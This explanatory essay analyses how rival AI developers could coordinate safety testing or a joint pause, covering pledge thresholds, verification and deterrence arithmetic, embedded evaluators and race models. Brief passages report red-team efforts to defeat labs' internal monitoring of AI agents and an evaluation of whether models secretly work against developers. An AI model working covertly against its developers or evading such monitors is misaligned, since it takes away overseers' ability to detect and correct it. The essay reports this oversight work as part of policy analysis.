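With more than two companies, whoever drafts the pledge has to decide how many signatures it needs. Suppose six companies have prisoner's-dilemma payoffs. As in the first payoff table, a company that tests loses 1 and gives away 3, but its five rivals now split the 3 points equally, 0.6 each. The next table shows what companies gain, compared with a race in which nobody tests, if exactly the required number sign. Its last column assumes that each company is willing to sign with probability 0.9, independently of the others.

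| Signatures required | Gain to each signatory | Gain to each outsider | Chance that enough are willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | over 99% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 | 98% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 3.0 | 89% |
| 6 | 2.0 | none left outside | 53% |

A low requirement is easy to meet, but it encourages companies to stay out. Once three have signed, a fourth would lose 1 by joining and gain nothing, because the first three have to test anyway. If all six have to sign, nobody can benefit from staying out, but a single refusal keeps the pledge from taking effect.

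Each signatory adds 2 points to the group's total gain. Multiplying that total by the chance of success gives expected gains of 6.0, 7.9, 8.9 and 6.4 points for requiring three, four, five and six signatories, so requiring five is best. Requiring all six is better only if each company is at least 97 per cent likely to be willing. These figures depend on the companies agreeing who stays outside, which might be the hardest part of the negotiation because the outsider gains more than twice as much as a signatory.

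But if one early release would spoil the benefit for everybody, all six have to sign. Counting signatories is also a poor rule when some companies matter more than others. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, needed at least eleven ratifications from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. A similar rule for AI developers could require signatures from named leading companies, or from companies that together hold a minimum share of the world's computing power.

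Each company could also choose its own condition. Suppose one of six companies will test if at least three companies do, including itself. Three will test if at least four do, one will test only if all six do, and the last refuses. The largest group whose conditions all hold has four members. If the last company had been willing to join a group of six, all six would have tested, so its refusal keeps both itself and the company that required all six out of the pledge.

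### Experiments on conditional pledges

Reischmann and Oechssler tested this last scheme in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for Public Good Provision in Dynamic Settings* (2018). Players in the laboratory offered to contribute to a common project if at least a certain number of people contributed in total. They contributed more than players who chose whether to give without setting conditions.

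An older experiment suggests that a guarantee against cooperating alone isn't enough. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), Dawes, Orbell and colleagues gave $5 to each member of groups of seven. If enough members gave up their $5, all seven received $10. In the basic version, contributors lost their money if too few others gave. A second version refunded them, which removed the fear of giving in vain. In a third, if enough members gave, the rest had to give up their $5 too, which removed the temptation to let others pay.

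About nine in ten people contributed in the third version, compared with about six in ten in the other two, so the refund made little difference. This is consistent with Schneider and Shields's finding that most players seemed to defect out of temptation rather than fear. A pledge that lapses if too few sign works like the refund, so it may attract few extra signatures unless companies also believe they can't profit by staying out.

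Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared different things a group could negotiate about. Players differed in what they gained from a common project and what they paid for it, and they could stay out of the negotiations. Some groups negotiated a separate commitment for each member, as countries do under the Paris climate agreement. Others negotiated one commitment that applied equally to all members, and a third set negotiated commitments tailored to each member's circumstances. The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation, whether or not the experimenters enforced it, and it benefited most from enforcement.

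The example of the six companies shows why a uniform commitment might help. A company that raises only its own commitment by one unit loses 1. If all six raise a common commitment by one unit, each company still loses 1 but receives 3 from the others. In the enforced versions of these experiments, players could be sure that the experimenter would carry out the agreement, but AI developers have no equivalent enforcer.

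### The conditions in AI developers' promises

AI developers have made several promises that refer to their competitors. OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was about to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, has included an appendix on commitments related to competitors since version 3.0. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which includes a statement about pausing jointly. Employees of several companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier" in July, and in September Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

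| Promise | What has to happen first | Who judges | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Charter** | A safety-conscious rival gets close to AGI before OpenAI | Nobody named | None stated |
| **Anthropic's policy** | Anthropic has a significant lead | Anthropic | Reputation |
| **Anthropic's June statement** | Other leading developers verifiably pause | Still to be agreed | None stated |
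| **The July letter** | Signatories promise nothing | Nobody | Nothing to breach |
| **Outside evaluators (September)** | Nothing | The evaluators can report | Reputation |

OpenAI's clause doesn't require the rival to promise anything in return. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) described Anthropic in September as winning the AI race. If he was right, OpenAI would have to judge whether its main competitor was safe enough and close enough to AGI to deserve its help, and it would lose its own business if the answer was yes.

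The clause's status is now unclear. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI listed it among the arrangements meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But Altman (2026) left it out of *Our principles*, a new statement in April, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, with the clause intact. Altman now expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further. He doesn't say what would trigger this or promise that OpenAI will stop competing.

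Anthropic's promise to pause now depends on its rivals. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the policy took effect in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

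A company with a significant lead risks less by pausing alone. If the payoff for testing alone in the stag hunt table rose from 0 to 1.8, the cooperation threshold would fall from 2/3 to 1/6. But pledges to pause only with such a lead can't produce a joint pause, because at most one developer can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race no developer would pause, even though that may be when they are most tempted to cut back on tests.

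People disagree about what Anthropic had previously promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an online post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The post also accepts that Anthropic had let people think it would pause alone. A commenter quoted an earlier account of such policies, which promised to delay development "if needed", and argued that reading this as "unless others carry on" would be strange.

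Anthropic updated the policy four more times by 8 July and described the first of these updates as minor. A company that can rewrite its own commitment can avoid openly breaching it by changing the terms first.

### A pause that needs everybody

In its June statement, Anthropic wrote that it would "expect" to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. This is a forecast, which is weaker than a promise. Anthropic also wrote that a credible pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Nobody has yet drafted a pledge with these terms for the companies to sign.

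American competition law may discourage companies from signing enforceable pledges to pause. Felstead explains that a company that pauses by its own decision faces little legal risk, because there is no agreement to challenge. But courts could see a formal pact to pause as an agreement to limit output, which they ordinarily condemn without hearing any justification. The features that would make the pact work, such as notification, verification and penalties for defection, would also prove that it existed. Companies could face years of litigation and triple damages for signing an enforceable pledge, but little legal risk for signing an empty one.

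Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient if each company made a separate contract with the same auditor. Such contracts are one version of a scheme that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in *Coordinated Pausing*. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, and the others, once notified, stop work on similar models. Work resumes when the model meets agreed safety standards. Because its rivals also stop, a developer loses less ground by failing a test and has less reason to hide the result. Felstead warns that courts could still treat the scheme as an agreement between competitors, since one company's failure limits another's output. He thinks the cleanest solution would be a law that requires developers to stop at set levels of capability, but he doesn't expect one soon.

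In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on AI safety urged the leading laboratories to coordinate their pace, but the letter gives the laboratories no legal protection. According to Felstead, state attorneys general could sue over a pause even if the federal government chose not to.

The July letter asked the American government to help create the tools for such a pledge. It requested support for an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" to pace AI development (text reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories had signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatures are some evidence that many people inside competing companies want the option of slowing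 down, but the letter doesn't commit them or their employers to doing so.

### One company's step and another's match

The first step of Amodei's September plan is to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, and Anthropic committed to this whether or not anyone else did. Only the second and third steps require coordination. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law requires it. The third is for the governments of those countries to seek agreements with authoritarian states.

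Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India reported in *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that neither man endorsed the full plan. OpenAI therefore matched the step that a company can take alone without slowing down, and nobody committed to the steps that would limit the pace.

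A promise to match another company also depends on what that company actually does. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argued in December that the laboratories had let evaluators in but had not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If OpenAI promised only to match Anthropic, it could give its evaluators less access whenever Anthropic did, and both could claim to have kept their word.

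### Unilateral delays since October

In late November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had begun some restraint of its own. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable. It also postponed the start of its next large training run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

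Amodei recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the industry, while Anthropic alone adopted one of 14 days. The difference is consistent with conditional cooperation, in which a company does a little by itself and would do more if the others had to as well, but also with wanting credit for a strict rule that Congress may never pass. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days inadequate. He optimistically supposes that AI is still six generations of models away from a critical level of capability, in which case waiting 14 days for each would add 84 days in all.

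Still, a short delay that is certain may add more time than a long one that requires everyone to join. A six-month joint pause with a 5 per cent chance of taking effect gives an average delay of about nine days. It would need a 23 per cent chance to match a guaranteed delay of six weeks. But if Anthropic delays regardless of what OpenAI does, OpenAI has no reason to slow down, because it gets the benefit either way.

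Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses the June statement as a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. The November delay doesn't depend on rivals, but outsiders never saw the original start date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume.

The commentary does find one reason to believe that Anthropic postponed the training run. The company had already disclosed the delay in October as a risk to investors, in the documents for its sale of shares. A false statement there can bring legal penalties, unlike one in an essay. But the disclosure doesn't oblige Anthropic to wait again.

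## Partial verification

Anthropic's delay would be better evidence of its intentions if an independent inspector had confirmed the original start date. But inspectors will mistakenly clear some companies that cheat and accuse some that don't. An unreliable inspection can still help a company decide whether to trust its rival. It can also deter the rival from cheating, which can take far less accuracy than justifying trust.

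### What a check does to a belief

Suppose a company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is keeping an agreement to test. An inspector examines the rival, using a method that passes 95 per cent of companies that comply and 30 per cent of those that cheat. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 500 comply and 475 of these pass. The other 500 cheat and 150 of these pass. The probability that a rival that passes is complying is 475/625, or 76 per cent. Of the 375 that fail, only 25 comply, so a failure lowers the probability to about 7 per cent.

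With the stag-hunt payoffs, the company needs at least a 2/3 probability that its rival will cooperate, so it should cooperate after a pass and defect after a failure. Its expected payoff is then about 2.68, compared with 2.5 from defecting without an inspection and 3 with a perfect inspection. The imperfect inspection provides only about a third of the benefit of a perfect one, mainly because the company still cooperates with a cheat 15 per cent of the time.

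The inspection is useful only to a company that is unsure enough for the result to change its decision. A company with a prior below about 0.39 stays under the threshold even after a pass, and one with a prior above about 0.97 stays over it even after a failure. Between these values, a second inspection can add a lot. Two passes raise a prior of 0.5 to 0.91 if the inspectors' errors are independent, but the second pass adds nothing if both inspectors rely on the same misleading records.

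Partial verification doesn't help in a single prisoner's dilemma with simultaneous moves, where even certainty that the rival will cooperate doesn't make cooperating worthwhile. When the game is repeated, an inspection can support cooperation by making it likely that a side that cheats will lose the other's cooperation later.

### How much detection deters a cheat

Let m be the probability that a company's cheating comes to light before the next round, and suppose for now that there are no false alarms. Once either company catches the other, both defect for good. A company that cheats gains T − R at once. With probability m, it also loses R − P in every later round. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

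T − R ≤ mδ(R − P)/(1 − δ)

With the payoffs in the first table, m must be at least (1 − δ)/(2δ), which is 1/2 when δ is 0.5 and 1/18 when δ is 0.9. The same condition applies to a company that plans to cheat every year until somebody catches it, because it faces the same gamble each year.

Two patient companies can therefore rely on an inspection that misses 94 per cent of cheats. The same inspection would be almost useless for judging an unknown rival, since a pass would raise the probability that the rival is cooperative from 0.5 to only about 0.51. It works as a deterrent because a company caught cheating would lose so much future cooperation.

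But the required m rises with T, the payoff from cheating. If T were 10 instead of 4, with δ still at 0.9, m would have to be at least 0.39. If T were above 21, even certain detection would not deter cheating. This is a serious problem if one round of cheating could decide a race. *When the world's at stake*, published in War on the Rocks, points out that some arms-control agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were equal and vulnerable. An AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint.

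### Why honest players sometimes punish one another

False alarms make deterrence more expensive. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) studied this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less so that prices stay high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price but can't see what the others produce. A low price may mean somebody has secretly produced more, or only that demand was weak. What looks like cheating may be an unusual reading in the data, a difficulty that the economist George Stigler raised in 1964 and Clarke (1983) also describes.

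In Green and Porter's model, firms restrict output as long as the price stays above a trigger level. If it falls below that level, they all produce more for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again. In equilibrium nobody cheats, and every firm can work this out, so they know that a low price was caused by weak demand. They start the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, any firm could secretly produce more and the others would blame weak demand.

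How long the punishment should last depends on how often cheating is falsely reported. Suppose an inspector announces once a year whether both companies have kept their agreement. The inspector reports cheating with probability 0.7 if one company has cheated and 0.05 if neither has. The payoffs are those of the first table and δ is 0.9.

If two honest companies respond to the first bad verdict by defecting for ever, they cooperate for 20 years on average and lose about 31 per cent of the gain from unbroken cooperation. If they instead defect for one year and then resume cooperating, they lose only about 4 per cent. Cheating is still unprofitable, because a cheat gains 1 immediately and can expect to lose about 1.12 later. Less patient companies need a longer punishment, and at δ = 0.5 the shortest that deters cheating is three years.

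### Inspections that reveal too much

Besides raising the occasional false alarm, inspection can harm an honest party by exposing its secrets. Coe and Vaynman, two political scientists, argue that this danger explains why arms control is so rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. The country with a weak point in DiGiovanni and Clifton's example kept inspectors out for this reason. If every inspection thorough enough to reassure one side reveals too much about the other, both keep arming even though they would prefer a limit.

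The trade-off also weakens deterrence. Suppose inspections expose secrets worth v points a year, whether or not the company is cheating. The immediate gain from cheating is still 1, but the agreement is now worth only 2 − v a year more than a race. At δ = 0.5, the detection condition becomes

m ≥ 1/(2 − v)

If v is 0.5, inspectors have to catch two-thirds of cheats instead of half. If v is 1, they have to catch all of them, and above 1, no inspection is good enough. But the companies would still prefer the agreement to a race as long as v is below 2. So an agreement can be better for both sides and still collapse because inspections reduce its value too much.

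Better monitoring technology can make an agreement easier to check, but a state could also use it to gain a military advantage. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) makes this point about small satellites and AI, which can collect and process more information about a rival's weapons.

How well a treaty can be verified depends on what inspectors have to see. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, as Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. States later spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't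 catch cheats and would put biodefence and trade secrets at risk.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and visited listed sites at short notice. For 13 years, each country also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants to check what came out. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* counts the treaty among those that stabilised competition between East and West. The inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a banned missile.

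The INF Treaty banned an entire class of missiles, so finding a single one would have proved a breach. Because these missiles were large and had no civilian use, inspectors at a factory gate could look for them without learning how the factory worked. Biological weapons are harder to check for because a culture of bacteria is tiny and vaccine laboratories use much of the same equipment as weapons programmes. To rule out a weapons programme, inspectors would need to see far more of a laboratory's work.

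The data centres that train the most powerful AI models are as hard to hide as a missile plant, but the same chips also do ordinary commercial work. Inspectors would most need to examine the models and the code that trains them, which are also what a rival would most like to copy.

### What inspectors could check at an AI developer

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how such inspections might work. The working paper, which had not been peer reviewed, draws on existing research and interviews with 18 experts. It covers rules on computing work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. States or companies would confidentially declare what their large data centres did, and inspectors would check that the declarations were true and complete and that the work followed the rules.

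The table applies this approach to the claims that would matter most in a joint slowdown.

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Known data centres did only the declared work** | Chip logs, traffic between chips, power readings | The tools need more development, and small jobs fall within their margin of error |
| **A model came from the declared training run** | Repeating parts of the run and comparing results | Both sides need secure computers that they trust |
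| **A model got the declared test result** | Running the test again on the same model | The result may not predict behaviour in other settings |
| **A model's use inside the company was as declared** | Data-centre records and interviews with staff | Checks on public products can't cover it, and small-scale use is hard to confirm |
| **There are no undeclared data centres** | Inspections of chips, national intelligence, whistleblowers | Nobody knows how reliable these would be |

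Baker and colleagues chose to account for computing power because AI chips have fewer uses outside AI than electricity does and are harder to overlook than stored data or algorithms. Their approach therefore gives much less assurance about small experiments or new ideas for training models. Inspectors could confirm that a developer followed a technical rule, such as a limit on the computing power used in training, without knowing whether the rule kept anyone safe. They also cannot learn a company's intentions by inspecting its chips.

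The evidence would come from six sources, which Baker and colleagues call layers. The three technical layers are security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The three human layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. The technical layers could give more exact evidence, but they are not yet secure enough to rely on. The human layers could start sooner, although their effectiveness is uncertain.

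Baker and colleagues stress that a verification system is only as strong as its weakest part. If inspectors catch 90 per cent of false training records but only 30 per cent of undeclared data centres, a company that wants to cheat can use an undeclared data centre and face only about a 30 per cent chance of being caught. Several checks on the same claim can make up for one another's weaknesses, provided they don't fail for the same reasons.

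Suppose each of six independent layers catches 30 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest companies. If one alarm is enough to find a company guilty, the system catches 88 per cent of cheats but wrongly convicts 26 per cent of honest companies. If two alarms are required, those figures fall to 58 per cent and about 3 per cent. At δ = 0.5, where the chance of detection must be at least a half, requiring two alarms is probably the better rule. A single alarm could still have consequences. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find ambiguous evidence could first ask for clarification, then run a focused investigation, and only later demand a temporary halt or a partial penalty.

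Inspectors may also be able to get the answer to a question without seeing the secret information it depends on. With Confidential Computing, a developer and an inspector could each put encrypted material into a secure chip, which would run an agreed test and release only the result. In the terms used above, this lowers v without lowering m. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted the technology with Anthropic and OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues, who think current versions are probably vulnerable to hackers.

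Even a secure test can measure the wrong thing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about situations outside the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Poor access makes this worse. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

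### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Under the accord, each company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes an independent assessment, and a committee of the company's board receives the reports. The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duty.

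The outside auditors have a narrower job than inspectors of a joint slowdown would have. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the clause under which they assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". To do this properly, they would have to see test results, monitoring alerts and how staff responded to those alerts. The clause does not require them to measure how much computing power a company uses or how quickly it trains new models. Their reports go to the company's own directors, and none of the four clauses requires anyone to share them with a rival.

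The accord also lets each company choose its auditor and sets no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A pass from a lenient auditor would provide little evidence. If an audit clears 95 per cent of companies with good controls and 80 per cent of those with bad ones, a pass raises the probability that a company has good controls from 0.5 to only 0.54.

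Two recent exercises suggest that the choice of auditor matters. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, lists both in its *Updates*. In March one of its researchers spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October METR reported that one of its staff and a Redwood Research employee had done the same at OpenAI, with similar results. An auditor who only read the companies' descriptions of these systems might well have approved them.

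In *Schellman CEO* (6 November 2026), Desai sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the accord does leave her question unanswered.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators, whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit, could see much more than an auditor who visits occasionally. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that the six-member team has offices, company hardware and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can't see customer data, privileged legal communications or certain details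 of how the models are built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the details about its models because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it may share them when an assessment really needs them.

METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove information only in categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly if it considers the cuts excessive. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes a three-tier system in which evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish.

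Some of the evaluators are more independent than others. METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies, although they give it access to their models. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for evaluations and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A rival could reasonably give less weight to a favourable report from a firm with such business to lose.

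METR has shown that it will disagree with a company that gives it access. On 5 November it published two reports based on Anthropic's internal data. This work began before the embedded programme and was separate from it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated this acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might plausibly have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then.

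Readers can't check most of the reasoning, however. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining the causes of the acceleration would give others a roadmap for going faster.

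Companies face the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe for states. An evaluator eases it by seeing the secrets and publishing only conclusions, but a rival then has to trust the evaluator. The conclusions may also alarm the rival, since evidence that a competitor is moving quickly can affect how hard others race.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators may see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo is sending six people for four months to assess whether training has encouraged models to work secretly against their developers, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

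OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so, which could be useful evidence. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which set a lower standard than that promise.

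For a joint slowdown, each company would also want to know whether the other was holding back as much as it was. One evaluator with access to both could compare them, but the companies fear that evaluators might carry secrets to a competitor. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that measures under discussion in October included a ban on evaluators working inside two laboratories at once. At Anthropic, even METR's other researchers can't see what the embedded team is doing. These precautions make companies more willing to let evaluators in, but make it harder for one evaluator to tell whether two rivals are keeping to the same agreement.

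## Models and experiments on technology races

An evaluator who worked inside two rival companies could tell each company whether it was ahead, and by how much. Learning this might calm both companies, or the trailing one might realize that it could win by skipping its tests. Researchers have built models of technology races to find out when each outcome occurs, and whether rivals will race anyway when they all fear that racing will lead to disaster.

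### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known of these models, in which n teams compete to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

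A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners on safety.

The safety level that teams choose in equilibrium depends on what they know:

1. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses s = μ/(ne), or 1 if that is lower. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and each extra win is worth es to it. But it also loses x whenever it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n.
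2. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e), again up to 1. More capable teams therefore take more care.
3. If everyone knows every capability, the most capable team wins with s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The second team could overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, but it already gets (1 − e)s by losing. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no higher than Δ/e.

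The next table uses these formulas to give the probability of disaster when μ is 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **2 teams, e = 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, e = 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| **5 teams, e = 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more teams and more enmity between them can make a race more dangerous. They were more surprised to find that more information can too.

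Adding teams can also reduce the risk. If μ is 1, each team knows only its own capability, and enmity is very low, at 0.05, the probability of disaster is 37 per cent with two teams and 31 per cent with five. The best of five teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can take more precautions. If μ and the teams' information stay the same, five teams are safer than two only when enmity is below 1/11.

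### When it is dangerous to know a rival's position

AI developers have some idea of their own capability, so the difference between the last two columns shows the effect of telling them their rivals' capability too. This can raise or lower the probability of a disaster. With two teams and μ = 1, revealing both capabilities never raises the probability on average, and at e = 0.5 it lowers it from 56 to 42 per cent. With μ = 2, revealing them raises the probability only when e is above about 0.29.

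These averages also combine very different races. With two teams, μ = 2 and e = 1, a disaster is certain if the teams learn that they are equal, because each keeps cutting precautions to get ahead of the other until neither takes any. If one team learns that it leads by at least 1, it can take every precaution and still win. A public report on two developers' progress could therefore make a lopsided race safer and a close one much more dangerous.

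Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) examined races between states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, cite them as agreeing with Armstrong and colleagues that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are level, and that a smaller advantage for the winner makes restraint easier. But the effect of uncertainty depends on whether rivals don't know each other's capabilities, or know them but still don't know who will win.

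Armstrong and colleagues left out the second kind of uncertainty, because in their model the team with the higher c − s always wins. If luck also matters, a team's chance of winning can be modelled as rising smoothly with its advantage, along an S-shaped logistic curve. Cutting corners then improves a team's chances only slightly, so it is less tempting. Two teams that know they are equal choose s = 2σ/e, where σ measures how much luck there is. With σ = 0.25 and e = 1, they choose s = 0.5, which lowers the probability of disaster from 100 to 50 per cent.

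Luck makes this race safer, but information about capabilities can still make it more dangerous. If μ is 1 and the other numbers stay the same, the probability of disaster is about 25 per cent when the teams know no capabilities and 43 per cent when they know both teams' capabilities. Without luck, these figures would be 50 and 67 per cent. The claim that information is dangerous is weakest for teams that already know their own strength and don't much mind losing.

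### When rules help and when they hurt

Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020) asked in *To Regulate or Not* whether regulators should intervene. In their model, some companies always develop safely, some always develop unsafely, and others play tit-for-tat. Companies tend to imitate those that earn more. Unsafe development is faster by a factor of v, but an unsafe winner loses everything with probability r.

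Suppose a company can win the prize soon, so its earnings along the way hardly matter. Two safe companies split the prize, and each gets 1/2. Two unsafe companies finish sooner and can start on the next race, so each gets (1 − r)v/2 in the same time. If an unsafe company races a safe one, the unsafe company gets (1 − r)v and the safe one gets nothing.

Two safe companies do better than two unsafe ones if r is above 1 − 1/v. But safe development spreads by imitation only if it also earns more in a population where half the companies are safe, which requires r to be above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, there are four ranges:

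| Risk to an unsafe winner (r) | Game between two companies | What spreads without rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Both prefer mutual unsafe development | Unsafe development |
| **33% to 67%** | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe development |
| **67% to 78%** | Stag hunt with a cooperation threshold above 1/2 | Unsafe development |
| **Above 78%** | Stag hunt with a cooperation threshold below 1/2 | Safe development |

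Rules that require safety help in the two middle ranges, where companies would be better off acting safely but don't do so on their own. The rules are unnecessary above 78 per cent, and below 33 per cent they make the companies poorer, which Han and colleagues regard as over-regulation.

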